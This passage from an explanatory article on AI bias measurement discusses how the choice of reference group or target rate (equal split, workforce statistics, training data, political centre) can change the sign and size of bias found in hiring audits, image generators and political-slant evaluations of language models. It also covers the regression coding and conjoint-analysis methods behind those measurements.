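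Their reference was a 60-year-old white man. They chose white and male because these groups have historically been privileged. They chose 60 only because it was the average of the ages they tested (20 to 100), which made it the natural zero in their regression.

A group's score is its log odds of a "yes" minus the reference man's. Log odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of "yes" divided by the chance of "no". If the reference man has a 50% chance of a "yes", a group with a score of +1 has a 73% chance. Claude favoured women, non-binary people and non-white people over him, and disfavoured people over 60. The race and gender effects were smaller when names replaced explicit labels.

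The age result shows how an arbitrary reference can determine whether a score is positive or negative. The regression fits a downward-sloping straight line to age, so everyone older than 20 would have a negative score if the reference age were 20, and everyone younger than 100 would have a positive score if it were 100. The slope would be the same either way, and so would the scores for race and gender, because the regression adds their effects to the effect of age and does not let one depend on another.

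### Hiring audits that point in different directions

The best-known audit to find a strong preference for White applicants is Wilson and Caliskan's *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024). It tested embedding models, an older kind of system that turns texts into lists of numbers so that a search tool can rank résumés by their similarity to a job description. According to *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026), which reanalyses their data, Wilson and Caliskan added 80 names to résumés based on real ones, to signal Black or White men or women.

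Three models ranked the résumés for nine occupations, which gives 27 tests. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) reports that White names came out ahead in 85.1% of the tests of race and male names in 51.9% of the tests of gender, or 14 of 27. In some of the other 13 gender tests, Wilson and Caliskan found no significant difference between male and female names. White men came out ahead of Black men in all 27 tests.

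In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) found the opposite pattern in chat models. They started with 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas, each with a résumé and an interview transcript. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral then rated every version from 1 to 5.

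With men and White people as the reference groups, the models generally rated women and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher. A later version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, extended the audit to eleven models and converted the rating gaps into differences of a few percentage points in hiring rates. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative suggests that the result may reflect overcorrection during training. That is possible, but the experiment had no unlabelled version, so we cannot tell whether the gaps reflect a bonus for women and minorities or a penalty for White men.

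The baseline does not explain why these two audits disagree about race, because both compare minority applicants with White ones. Differences in the models and tasks are more likely causes. Embedding models measure how similar two texts are, while chat models are trained to follow instructions and avoid offensive answers. One task was ranking résumés for nine occupations, and the other was rating teachers on a long application.

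Gao, Jiang and Yan provide cleaner evidence that measured bias depends on the model. They gave fourteen models the same candidates, prompt and reference groups, so a change of baseline can't have caused the differences between models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. Every model released in 2024 or later either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women. With only one model from 2023, these results are weak evidence for a historical trend.

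The task or the exact version of a model can matter too. In the teaching audit, GPT-3.5 gave higher ratings to women and minorities, the reverse of its preferences in the audit by Gao, Jiang and Yan. Both audits used White people and men as the reference, although one subtracted White scores from minority scores and the other did the reverse. The audits differed in the jobs, the amount of information and the form of the answer, and may also have used different versions of GPT-3.5. We can't tell from these two audits which of these differences caused the reversal.

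### Candidate A and Candidate B

The largest of the forced-choice hiring audits found a preference for women. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, showed 22 models a job description and two CVs for the same occupation, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. Each pair appeared twice, with the names swapped the second time, so differences between the CVs cancelled out. The models picked the woman in 56.9% of 30,690 decisions across 70 occupations, and every model picked women more often than men.

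The same models also rated the CVs one at a time, from 1 to 10. Women's average score was only 0.09 standard deviations higher than men's, and no individual model showed a significant difference. If a model always picked the CV with the higher separate score, it would choose women about 53% of the time, assuming normally distributed scores. By this rough calculation, removing ties accounts for less than half of the preference for women in the forced choice.

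Rozado then replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B". In the first version, A always stood for the man. The models picked A 52.3% of the time, so a table of results by gender would show a small preference for men, even though the prompts no longer indicated anyone's gender. The preference disappeared once Rozado alternated which gender each letter stood for, because the models had been responding to the letters.

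Here, a supposedly neutral condition could produce a false sign reversal. Subtracting the first masked result from the named one would also exaggerate the effect of gender. Women won 56.9% of the choices with names and 47.7% when masked as Candidate B, a difference of 9.2 percentage points. The difference is 6.9 points against the balanced version, where women won half.

Even the balanced version cannot show whether women received a bonus or men a penalty. When neither candidate has a gender and the letters alternate, each hidden gender should be chosen half the time, regardless of the model's gender bias. Telling a bonus from a penalty would require a choice between a named candidate and an unnamed one, as in the Singapore résumé test by Tan and colleagues. Rating each résumé separately, along with a nameless copy, can also help. In Webster's test, the fast DeepSeek model rated a human-resources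 résumé higher than the nameless copy only when it had a woman's name, which looks more like a bonus for women than a penalty for men.

The order of the CVs had a larger effect than gender. Rozado's models picked the first candidate 63.5% of the time. If the man always came first, and if the effects of order and gender added up, the models would pick him about 57% of the time, so the test could show a bias towards men.

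Baselines matter more when an audit has to report a ratio. Gaebler and colleagues describe New York City's Local Law 144, which requires employers to divide each group's selection rate by the rate for the most successful group. Every other group then has a ratio of 1 or less, so the audit can show only disadvantage. In Rozado's data, women are the baseline and men have a ratio of 43.1/56.9, or 0.76, which is below the 0.8 threshold at which a US federal guideline treats a gap as a particular concern. The separate ratings of the same CVs would have suggested almost no gap.

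The cut-off for success can also reverse the direction of measured bias, even when the reference group stays the same. Gaebler and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's ratings of the original applicants, with White applicants as the reference. Black and Hispanic applicants received the top score more often than White applicants, but White applicants did better when a 4 also counted as a success. The sample was too small for precise estimates, and real differences between the applicants may have contributed.

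### Who gets hired and who gets dismissed

In a separate set of experiments, *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026) had 20 models choose between a man and a woman in 12 situations where being chosen was favourable, such as promotions and mortgages, and 12 where it was unfavourable, such as layoffs and evictions. Women received 56.4% of the favourable choices and 48.7% of the unfavourable ones.

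The rate at which the models chose women minus the rate at which they chose men was +12.8 percentage points in favourable situations and −2.6 in unfavourable ones. The sign flips, but women benefit both times, because being chosen less often for a layoff is an advantage. A measure of who benefits would give +12.8 and +2.6. The preference was much weaker in the unfavourable situations, where almost no individual model showed a significant difference.

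Other reversals remain even after researchers account for what the answer means. In *DeFrame*, Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) rewrote the 70 decisions from Tamkin and colleagues so that "no" became the favourable answer, and gave both versions to eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their score always compares a group's favourable decisions with those for men, so a change of sign means that the favoured group has changed.

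For women, the sign changed in three of the eight models. The largest shift was in Qwen2.5 7B, from +0.090 with the original questions to −0.694 with the reversed ones. If men had a 50% chance of a favourable answer in each version, women would have a 52% chance in the first and 33% in the second. For non-binary people, Google's Gemma 3 12B went from +0.215 to −0.247. Those two scores average −0.016, which would look like almost no bias.

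One possible explanation is that a model tends to answer "yes" about a group whether the question is positive or negative. That would help the group when "yes" means approving a loan and hurt it when "yes" means refusing one. Misreading the negative question could have the same effect, and Lim and colleagues cite earlier evidence that language models often misinterpret negation.

A similar habit may explain one of their results on BBQ, where a positive score means that answers follow stereotypes. On questions about disability, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B scored −13.3 when the wording was positive or neutral and +28.1 when it was negative. The model would produce this pattern if it tended to name the disabled person whether asked who was capable or who was not. The positive and neutral questions alone would have shown a bias in favour of disabled people.

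## When zero is an outside standard: equal shares, real-world rates and the political centre

When the baseline is a target rate, such as an equal split or women's real-world share of jobs, measured bias is the difference between the model's rate and that target. Using a different country's job statistics can therefore reverse the direction of the measured bias, even if the model's output stays the same.

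### One occupation, five targets

Suppose women hold 85% of the jobs in an occupation, and a model writing stories about people in that occupation makes the main character a woman 75% of the time. The model over-represents women by 25 percentage points relative to an equal split and under-represents them by 10 relative to the workforce. The table adds three other targets, all with invented figures.

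| Target | Women's share | Model's 75% minus the target |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 50% | +25 |
| Workers in this country today | 85% | −10 |
| Workers in this country 20 years ago | 91% | −16 |
| Workers in another country today | 72% | +3 |
| People who apply for these jobs | 70% | +5 |

The appropriate target depends on the task. For a story set in the present, the current workforce of the country where it is set is a natural comparison. For a hiring tool, the applicants are usually a better one, because an employer can only choose among people who apply.

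### The same reversal in real tests

*Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) uses an equal split as zero. The four image generators drew women in 91.5% of their pictures of nurses and 63.25% of their pictures of housekeepers, so by this standard both jobs show a bias towards women. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) uses US labour statistics, in which women make up 87% of registered nurses and about 89% of maids and housekeeping cleaners. Against those figures, the generators over-represent women among nurses by 4.5 points and under-represent them among housekeepers by about 26 points.

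Gupta and Brown made 8,000 images with four versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. In ten jobs that women have historically dominated, the newest version, SD 3 Medium, drew women 54.8% of the time. That is 4.8 points above an equal split but 26.0 points below women's actual share of the workforce in those jobs. Its predecessor, SDXL, drew women 34.5% of the time, which is too few by either standard.

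Jobs held mostly by men can produce the opposite reversal. The three older versions showed women in 12% to 20% of their pictures of pilots. About 9% of US pilots are women, so these versions showed too many women by the workforce standard and far too few by the equal-split standard.

*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) reports a result close to the invented example. In 25 stereotypically female professions, 77.5% of the generated images showed women, compared with 83.0% of US workers and 80.3% of workers worldwide. The generators over-represented women by 27.5 points against an equal split, but under-represented them by 5.5 points against the US workforce and 2.8 points against the global one. Neither workforce gap was statistically significant. Contreras obtained the labour figures by asking four language models to look them up, so the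 standard may contain errors.

The direction of bias is easy to misstate even when the figures are available. Contreras writes that the images of these professions showed fewer men than the workforce, but the paper's tables show more. In the United States, men made up 22.5% of the people in the images and 17.0% of the workforce.

Contreras also scored each generator on how much it exaggerated the imbalance in the labour data, averaging its results for male and female professions. Google's Imagen 4 Fast scored +0.60% with US data and −2.00% with global data. With only 25 images in each category, this change of sign could easily be noise. The US average is close to zero because the model exaggerated the imbalance by about 22% in male professions and reduced it by about 21% in female ones.

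### Which workers count?

Official job categories rarely match the word in a prompt. Women make up about 29% of US janitors and building cleaners and 89% of maids and housekeeping cleaners. For the prompt "cleaner", Gupta and Brown used a weighted average of 46%. The generators they tested drew women 8% to 20% of the time, below all three figures. If a generator had drawn women 40% of the time, the result would have been +11 percentage points relative to the janitor figure, −49 relative to the maid figure and −6 relative to the weighted average.

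A real-world baseline also depends on the country. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) sorts occupations into five groups by women's share of each occupation in Finland, and notes that some would belong to a different group elsewhere. Its baseline for each group is a range, such as 60% to 90% women. The image generator Ideogram matched that group because 64.8% of the people in its images were women. If the baseline were the middle of the range, 75%, Ideogram's share would be about 10 points too low.

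Comparisons with real-world rates are also harder when the sources count race differently. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had four language models invent more than 1.5 million workers in 41 US occupations. On average, the share of White workers was about 31 percentage points lower than in the labour statistics. But those statistics can count one person as both White and Hispanic, so their shares add up to more than 100%, while the models gave fewer than 1% of their workers more than one racial label. Some of the shortfall therefore comes from this difference in counting.

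An average can also match a target while every occupation misses it. Suppose women hold half the jobs in two occupations, and a model makes everyone in one a woman and everyone in the other a man. The errors are +50 and −50 percentage points, which average to zero. DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium came close to this, giving every invented worker in the typical occupation the same gender. Van der Linden and colleagues therefore also measured how varied the workers were within each occupation.

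A model can overrepresent women relative to the workforce in almost every occupation and still rank nursing as more female than engineering. For *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) had ten language models write stories about people in 106 occupations. In every model, men's average share was 14 to 29 percentage points below their share of the US workforce. But the order of occupations in the stories, from most female to most male, matched people's stereotypes more closely than it matched labour statistics.

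### Bias amplification: the training data as zero

The model's training data can also serve as the target. Bias amplification is the output share minus the training-data share. If 70% of the training pictures of nurses show women and 80% of the generated ones do, the model has amplified the imbalance by 10 percentage points. A result of zero means the model matches the share in its training data, however unequal that share is.

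Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, measured amplification in Stable Diffusion for 62 occupations with the formula

*A* = |*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|

where *G* is the percentage of women in the generated images and *T* the percentage in the training images. In their example, women appear in 25% of the training images of engineers and 10% of the generated ones, so *A* is 40 − 25, or 15 points.

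This formula still uses an equal split as its reference point, because both distances are measured from 50. If women's share rose from 25% to 75%, *A* would be zero even though the majority had changed from men to women. Seshadri and colleagues left out occupations where the majority changed in this way.

The first comparison used training images whose captions mentioned the occupation, and amplification averaged 12.57 points. But more than half of those captions stated the person's gender, while the prompts never did. People also tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions stated it for 68% of female mechanics and 30% of male ones. Among engineers whose captions did not state a gender, only 10% were women, the same share as in the generated images.

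The next table shows what happened when the researchers kept the generated images and chose more comparable training images.

| Training images used as the baseline | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| All captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Captions that do not state gender | 8.66 points |
| Captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 points |
| Captions worded most like the prompts that do not state gender | 4.35 points |

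When the researchers used the original captions as prompts, amplification fell to 0.68 points. That figure slightly understates the model's amplification, because many captions specified gender. For captions that didn't, amplification was 2.05 points. Most of the original 12.57 points therefore came from comparing pictures with different descriptions.

Language models complicate the comparison because they go through several stages of training. *How far can bias go?* (2024) compares an early version of OLMo, a language model whose training data is public, to the text it first learned from. The model closely followed the gender proportions in that text but gave women a lower share than the text did in every occupation.

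Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, found a shift in the other direction in its successor, OLMo 3. They asked the model for stories about people in 15 occupations without stating a gender. It wrote about women more often than their share of the 2025 US workforce, except in the most male-dominated jobs.

Each later stage of training made OLMo 3 more likely to write female characters. By the last stage, the odds of a female character were 3.14 times those of the original model, enough to turn a 50% chance into 76%. Yet the examples used in the first of these stages mostly associate the 15 occupations with men. Words referring to women, such as "she" and "mother", were 7.7% more common in those examples than words referring to men, but Gadhia and colleagues consider this difference too small to explain the shift, and the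 cause is still unclear.

### What each target is good for

One argument for an equal split is that pictures and stories influence what people think they can become. Van der Linden and colleagues cite research in which people who do not see themselves in a profession are less likely to imagine a career in it. An equal split also avoids treating the results of past discrimination as correct. It is harder to define for race, because each group's share depends on how many groups are listed, with 25% each for four groups and 20% each for five.

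Accuracy matters more when people rely on the output to learn about the world. A company that uses invented customers to plan a product needs them to resemble its real ones. Too much diversity can also mislead, as when Google's image generator drew people of colour as Nazi soldiers. But output that matches the workforce can make existing inequality look natural. Van der Linden and colleagues, and Gadhia and colleagues, use labour statistics as a reference point without treating them as an ideal.

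The training-data baseline suits the more modest aim of not widening existing gaps. It separates bias the model adds from bias already in the data, which helps a developer decide whether to change the data or the training. A model can meet this standard and still depict very few engineers as women. Seshadri and colleagues point out that preserving a bias may itself be undesirable, and that comparisons with training data and with the real world measure different things.

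Whether a result counts as overcorrection also depends on the target. Women are 23% of US chefs, but the four models in the study by van der Linden and colleagues made 59% to 100% of chefs women. A rise to 50% would meet a target of equal shares but overshoot the real-world share by 27 points, while 100% is too high by either standard.

### Where is the political centre?

Tests of political slant have no obvious equivalent of a 50% share. A common approach is to give the model a questionnaire and treat the midpoint of its scale as zero. Suppose the scale runs from −10 on the left to +10 on the right. A model scores −2, and the average voter scores −4 in one country and +1 in another. The model is then left of the midpoint and of the average voter in the second country, but right of the average voter in the first.

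The midpoint also depends on the questions. Replacing a moderate left-wing statement with a radical one could make the model agree less often and appear to move right. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*. Models often classified news articles as left-leaning when the original label was neutral. The models' centre therefore differs from that of the original labels, but this result cannot show which is right.

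A second approach uses the judgments of a specified group of people. In a study by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, 10,007 Americans compared answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, giving 180,126 ratings. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that both Democrats and Republicans thought nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. They rated OpenAI's models the most slanted and Google's Gemini models the most neutral. Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025) quotes the researchers' finding that one widely used model leaned left on 24 of the 30 topics.

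Because both parties agree, the result is harder to dismiss as partisan complaint. But it still measures how slanted the answers seem to Americans, and an accurate answer can seem slanted to someone who expected different facts. The same answers might seem right-wing in another country.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, 2026) avoids a single left-right scale by asking whether people on opposing sides of an issue approve of an answer. A neutral answer should win as much approval as possible while keeping the two sides' approval balanced. Balance alone is not enough, because an answer that only 20% of each side likes is balanced but poor. In 208,152 ratings from 7,434 people, the usual answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama leaned liberal, while those of xAI's Grok did not. Someone must still choose the issues and decide which groups are on opposing sides.

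Governments can also set the centre. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) explains that a US executive order requires government suppliers' chatbots to be free of political bias, but defines bias partly by the government's own positions on disputed issues. Under that definition, a change of government could change a model's measured bias even if the model stayed the same.

### Do mirrored prompts avoid the problem?

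The third approach is to send matching requests from opposing sides to a model and check whether it treats them equally. A tester might ask for one essay in favour of the Democrats' healthcare policy and another in favour of the Republicans'. Zero means only that the two essays are equally good, so the tester doesn't have to decide which policy is moderate or what the average voter thinks.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports what is probably the largest test of this kind by an AI company, with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers in each pair were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Google ranked above OpenAI, as it did in the ratings by Americans, although the model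 versions may differ. The conditions were not quite equal, because the Claude models had standing instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no standing instructions.

Graders can disagree about what equal treatment means. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 92% of the pairs they both graded, and their results differed most for Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one answer was polite and neutral but did not do what the user asked.

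For OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company wrote five questions on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranged from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking graded each answer on its own, on a scale from 0 to 1, for faults such as giving personal opinions, covering only one side or amplifying the user's anger. The worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than the older ones.

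Zero on this scale means a faultless answer. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not score zero, so a model's score is easier to interpret next to theirs. OpenAI also found that charged liberal questions made answers less objective than charged conservative ones did. This could mean the models are more sympathetic to liberals, or that the liberal questions were more provocative. One liberal question mentions racism and dying children, while the conservative question on the same topic mentions an invasion, and no neutral scale can show whether the two are equally charged.

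The main objection to mirrored prompts is that they depend on a choice of midpoint. Suppose a model writes its best essays when defending a top tax rate of 35%, and its essays lose one point of quality for each percentage point that the assigned rate differs from 35%.

| Rates in the pair | Halfway point | Points lost, higher rate | Points lost, lower rate | Apparent bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 30% | 40% | 15 | 5 | Towards lower taxes |
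| 45% and 25% | 35% | 10 | 10 | None |
| 40% and 20% | 30% | 5 | 15 | Towards higher taxes |

Each pair of mirrored prompts implies a centre halfway between its two demands, even though the tester never names one. If the pairs use the positions of the two main US parties, the centre is halfway between those parties. Testers also have to decide which topics to include and how much weight to give each. Anthropic focused on US politics and weighted every pair equally, but acknowledged that a better test might give more weight to the issues that matter most to the public. Mirrored prompts still have the advantage that anyone can read the pairs and object to them. Testers can also add pairs in which neither side should come out ahead, such as pairs about two neutral countries.

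Equal treatment may also be the wrong aim when the evidence is uneven. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) borrows Wikipedia's rule that an article should present significant viewpoints in proportion to their support in reliable sources. Suppose 90% of reliable sources support one view and 10% another, and a model gives the minority view 30% of its answer. The minority view's share is then 20 points too low by equal treatment and 20 points too high by Wikipedia's rule. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) responds to this problem by setting different standards for different requests, such as factual questions and requests to argue for one side.

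An even-handedness score also has no direction. Llama 4's 66% shows that it treated many pairs unequally, but not which side it favoured. *Clash of Languages* (2026) applies Anthropic's grading method in several languages and adds a direction by subtracting the refusals and caveats in answers arguing for a proposal from those in answers arguing against it. A positive result means that the model was more reluctant to argue against. To turn this into a left-right measure, a researcher still has to decide which side of each proposal counts as left.

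Evaluations disagree about which way Grok leans. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* cites some that place it on the left with most other models, and another that found it to be the only right-leaning model of eight. They may disagree partly because they used different versions of Grok, different questions and different definitions of the political centre. Grok's 96% in Anthropic's test doesn't resolve the disagreement, because a model can argue equally well for both sides when asked to and still lean one way when it answers an ordinary question.

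## Comparing bias between models or between subgroups

Evaluations often rank models by bias, as Anthropic's test did for political even-handedness. When each model's score is a difference from a reference group, the ranking can depend on which group the tester picked. The reason is easiest to see in regression, the usual statistical tool for such comparisons.

### Why a regression leaves one group out

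A regression predicts an outcome by adding a coefficient for each feature to a starting value, the intercept. When a feature has several categories, the regression cannot determine both an intercept and a separate coefficient for every category. *Dummy variables and their interactions in regression analysis* (Te Grotenhuis and Thijs, 2015) explains why, using the body mass index (BMI) of 3,323 Dutch adults. The average BMI was 26.12 for people with a low level of education, 24.94 for the middle level and 24.29 for the high level. These three averages are not enough to determine four unknowns, the intercept and three coefficients. Adding 1 to the intercept and subtracting 1 from every coefficient would leave the predictions unchanged.

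The usual solution is to omit one category, which fixes its coefficient at zero. With low education omitted, the intercept is 26.12 and the coefficients are −1.18 for middle and −1.83 for high. With middle education omitted, the intercept is 24.94 and the coefficients are +1.18 for low and −0.65 for high. Both versions predict the same three averages.

This method is called dummy coding. Other codings keep a coefficient for every group and use an average as the baseline. All of them fit one pattern. If *m*<sub>g</sub> is the average for group *g* and the weights *w*<sub>g</sub> add up to 1, then

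intercept = Σ *w*<sub>g</sub>*m*<sub>g</sub>

*b*<sub>g</sub> = *m*<sub>g</sub> − intercept

where *b*<sub>g</sub> is the group's coefficient. The table applies this to the invented résumé scores from earlier (6.3 for A, 6.6 for B and 6.0 for C), supposing that A makes up 60% of the sample, B 30% and C 10%.

| Coding | Weights | Intercept | Coefficient for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy coding, B omitted | 1 for B, 0 for the others | 6.60 | −0.60 |
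| Effect coding | Equal for every group | 6.30 | −0.30 |
| Weighted effect coding | Each group's share of the sample | 6.36 | −0.36 |

The intercept plus the coefficient is 6.0 in every row. In an ordinary regression without interactions, the coding therefore changes the interpretation of the results but not the predicted scores.

### Which model is harsher on group C?

If a second model scores the same résumés, comparing the two models adds an interaction between group and model, which captures whether a group's effect depends on the model.

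| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 1 minus model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 6.3 | 6.0 | +0.3 |
| Group B | 6.6 | 6.7 | −0.1 |
| Group C | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| C minus A | −0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |
| C minus B | −0.6 | −0.7 | +0.1 |

Both models give C the same score, but model 1 appears harsher on C when A is the reference group, and model 2 appears harsher when B is the reference group.

Let *C*<sub>1</sub> and *C*<sub>2</sub> be the two models' scores for group C, and *R*<sub>1</sub> and *R*<sub>2</sub> their scores for the reference group. Rearranging the comparison gives

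(*C*<sub>1</sub> − *R*<sub>1</sub>) − (*C*<sub>2</sub> − *R*<sub>2</sub>) = (*C*<sub>1</sub> − *C*<sub>2</sub>) − (*R*<sub>1</sub> − *R*<sub>2</sub>)

The left side is a difference of differences, which a study would normally report. The right side shows that this figure includes the difference in how the two models treat the reference group. In the example, *C*<sub>1</sub> − *C*<sub>2</sub> is zero, so the whole result comes from the reference group. Model 1 appears less favorable to C in the first comparison only because it is more favorable to A than Model 2 is.

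Switching between two reference groups flips the sign whenever C's entry in the last column of the table lies between theirs, as 0 lies between −0.1 and +0.3. This takes at least three groups. With two groups, each model has only one gap, so Gao, Jiang and Yan's ranking of fourteen models, which compared Black and White names, doesn't have this problem.

The choice of reference group can also decide whether a result is statistically significant. Suppose each of the six averages has a standard error of 0.05 and the errors are independent. The difference of differences then has a standard error of √(4 × 0.05²), or 0.1. The result is three standard errors from zero with A as the reference group but only one with B, so a paper using A would report that model 1 is harsher on C, while a paper using B would report no clear difference.

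If the baseline is an average, the comparison still depends on how the groups are weighted. If A has weight *w*<sub>A</sub> and B has weight *w*<sub>B</sub>, the difference of differences for C is 0.1*w*<sub>B</sub> − 0.3*w*<sub>A</sub>. Equal weights give −0.07, so model 1 looks slightly harsher, but model 2 looks harsher once B has more than three times A's weight. Using an unlabelled control can also affect the comparison, because a model that is unusually hard on anonymous applicants will look kinder to C.

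Comparing each pair of groups separately gives a clearer answer. Model 1 puts A 0.3 points above C, while model 2 scores them equally. Model 2 puts B further above both A and C than model 1 does. Which model is harsher on C therefore depends on which group C is compared with.

Reversals like this occur in real data too. Te Grotenhuis and Thijs also split their sample by sex. Men's average BMI was 26.07, 25.25 and 24.70 from low to high education, and women's was 26.16, 24.69 and 23.87. With low education as the baseline, the coefficient for middle education is −0.82 for men and −1.47 for women, which is 0.65 lower for women. With high education as the baseline, it is 0.55 for men and 0.82 for women, which is 0.27 higher for women. The choice of omitted category similarly affects the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which splits a gap between groups into parts.

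### Subgroups in conjoint experiments

Political scientists know the problem from conjoint experiments, in which respondents choose between two profiles, such as candidates for office, with randomly assigned features. Hiring tests of language models have much the same design when they vary several details of a CV at once.

The standard result is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines it as the average change in the probability of choosing a profile when one feature changes from a reference level to another level, with the other features held fixed and then averaged over. As Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, show, it is also the difference between two marginal means:

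AMCE(*a*, *r*) = *μ*(*a*) − *μ*(*r*)

A marginal mean, *μ*(*a*), is the share of profiles with level *a* that respondents chose, averaged over everything else that varied. If respondents choose 54% of the candidates who are veterans and 46% of those who are not, the AMCE of being a veteran is 8 percentage points.

The AMCE has a clear causal meaning because researchers randomise the features, but it can mislead when they use it to describe how much people like something. *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments* (Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley, 2019) reports that most published conjoint analyses use it this way, often by comparing AMCEs between subgroups such as supporters of different parties. Each subgroup's AMCE is measured relative to that subgroup's own view of the reference level, so if the subgroups disagree about the reference level, the disagreement affects every other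 comparison.

Using examples from published articles, Leeper and colleagues show that conclusions about subgroup differences can have "arbitrary sign, size, and significance". Randomisation does not prevent this, because it makes each AMCE a valid effect but does not make the subgroups' marginal means for the reference level equal. A simple check is to compare those two means. If they are the same, the difference between the subgroups' AMCEs equals the difference between their marginal means, and the comparison is safe.

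Their first remedy is to compare the marginal means directly, which requires no reference level. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey on AI regulation, follows this advice. Its 14,239 respondents each judged nine pairs of proposals. The main text reports marginal means, and a supplement reports the AMCEs.

Their other remedy is an omnibus *F*-test, which asks whether the subgroups differ at all before anyone interprets individual differences. The researcher fits one regression in which the features have the same effects in every subgroup, and another with interactions that let the effects differ. If RSS<sub>0</sub> and RSS<sub>1</sub> are the sums of squared prediction errors in the two regressions, then

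*F* = [(RSS<sub>0</sub> − RSS<sub>1</sub>)/*q*] / [RSS<sub>1</sub>/(*n* − *p*)]

where *q* is the number of added interactions, *n* the number of observations and *p* the number of coefficients in the larger regression. A large *F* means that the interactions improve the predictions by more than chance would explain. Each regression makes the same predictions whichever level it omits, so *F* is the same too.

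For the two résumé models, the test would check whether the differences of +0.3, −0.1 and 0 are all equal. If model 2 gave everyone half a point more than model 1, the differences would be equal, and the test should usually detect no interaction. A significant result shows that the models treat the groups differently relative to each other, but it doesn't identify which group accounts for the difference.

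The test can also give misleading results when an experiment has many features and few respondents. *Identifying Subgroup and Context Effects in Conjoint Experiments* (Wang, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Liu and Shiraito that finds more false positives in that situation. Liu and Shiraito recommend adaptive shrinkage, which pulls noisy estimates towards zero, as the default correction when researchers know little about which effects exist.

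### What marginal means leave open

A marginal mean is the average outcome under one condition, so it cannot on its own establish a causal effect, which Holland's formula defines as a difference between two conditions. For example, a share of 54% for veterans does not on its own show what being a veteran changes.

In a forced choice between two profiles, the grand mean is 50% because one profile in every pair wins. An option's distance from 50% depends on which other options the researchers included, so 50% is not a natural zero.

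Scores on a rating scale have a different problem, because one model may give higher scores overall than another. If model 2 added a point to every score, group C's marginal mean would be 7.0 under model 2 and 6.0 under model 1. Model 2 would seem to favor C more than model 1 does, although the gaps between model 2's groups would be the same as before. The extra point matters to a company with a fixed pass mark, but not to one that hires the top ten applicants.

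Neither a marginal mean nor an AMCE measures what the majority prefers. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) points out that an AMCE mixes the direction of preferences with their strength, so its sign can differ from the majority's preference. The same can happen across the jobs in an audit. Suppose a model is 10 percentage points more likely to pick the woman for seven of ten jobs and 50 points more likely to pick the man for the other three. The average is 8 points in favour of men, although the model favours women for most jobs.

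Comparisons between language models and people need the same care. Hung and colleagues replaced the human respondents in six published conjoint studies with five models, giving each simulated respondent the demographic details and profiles of a real one. The models often matched each feature's overall popularity and sometimes the direction of its effect, but they did poorly on effect sizes and differences between subgroups.

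Even whether a model and people agree on the direction of effects can depend on the reference level. Suppose people choose three options 40%, 50% and 60% of the time, while a model chooses them 40%, 62% and 48% of the time. With the first option as the reference, both effects are positive for people and for the model, so they agree on both signs. With the second as the reference, the effects are −10 and +10 points for people and −22 and −14 points for the model, so they agree on only one of the two signs.

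### When the reference group changes the predictions

In the regressions so far, the choice of reference has affected only how the results read. It also affects the predictions when the researcher shrinks the coefficients towards zero. Shrinkage is common when there are many groups and little data on each, because it reduces the risk of mistaking random fluctuations for real differences.

The lasso, a popular method, penalizes the absolute size of regression coefficients and can set small ones to exactly zero. *Sparse Modeling of Categorial Explanatory Variables* (Gertheiss and Tutz, 2010) explains that under dummy coding, each coefficient is a group's difference from the reference group, so the lasso penalizes only those differences. Choosing another reference group therefore gives a different regression.

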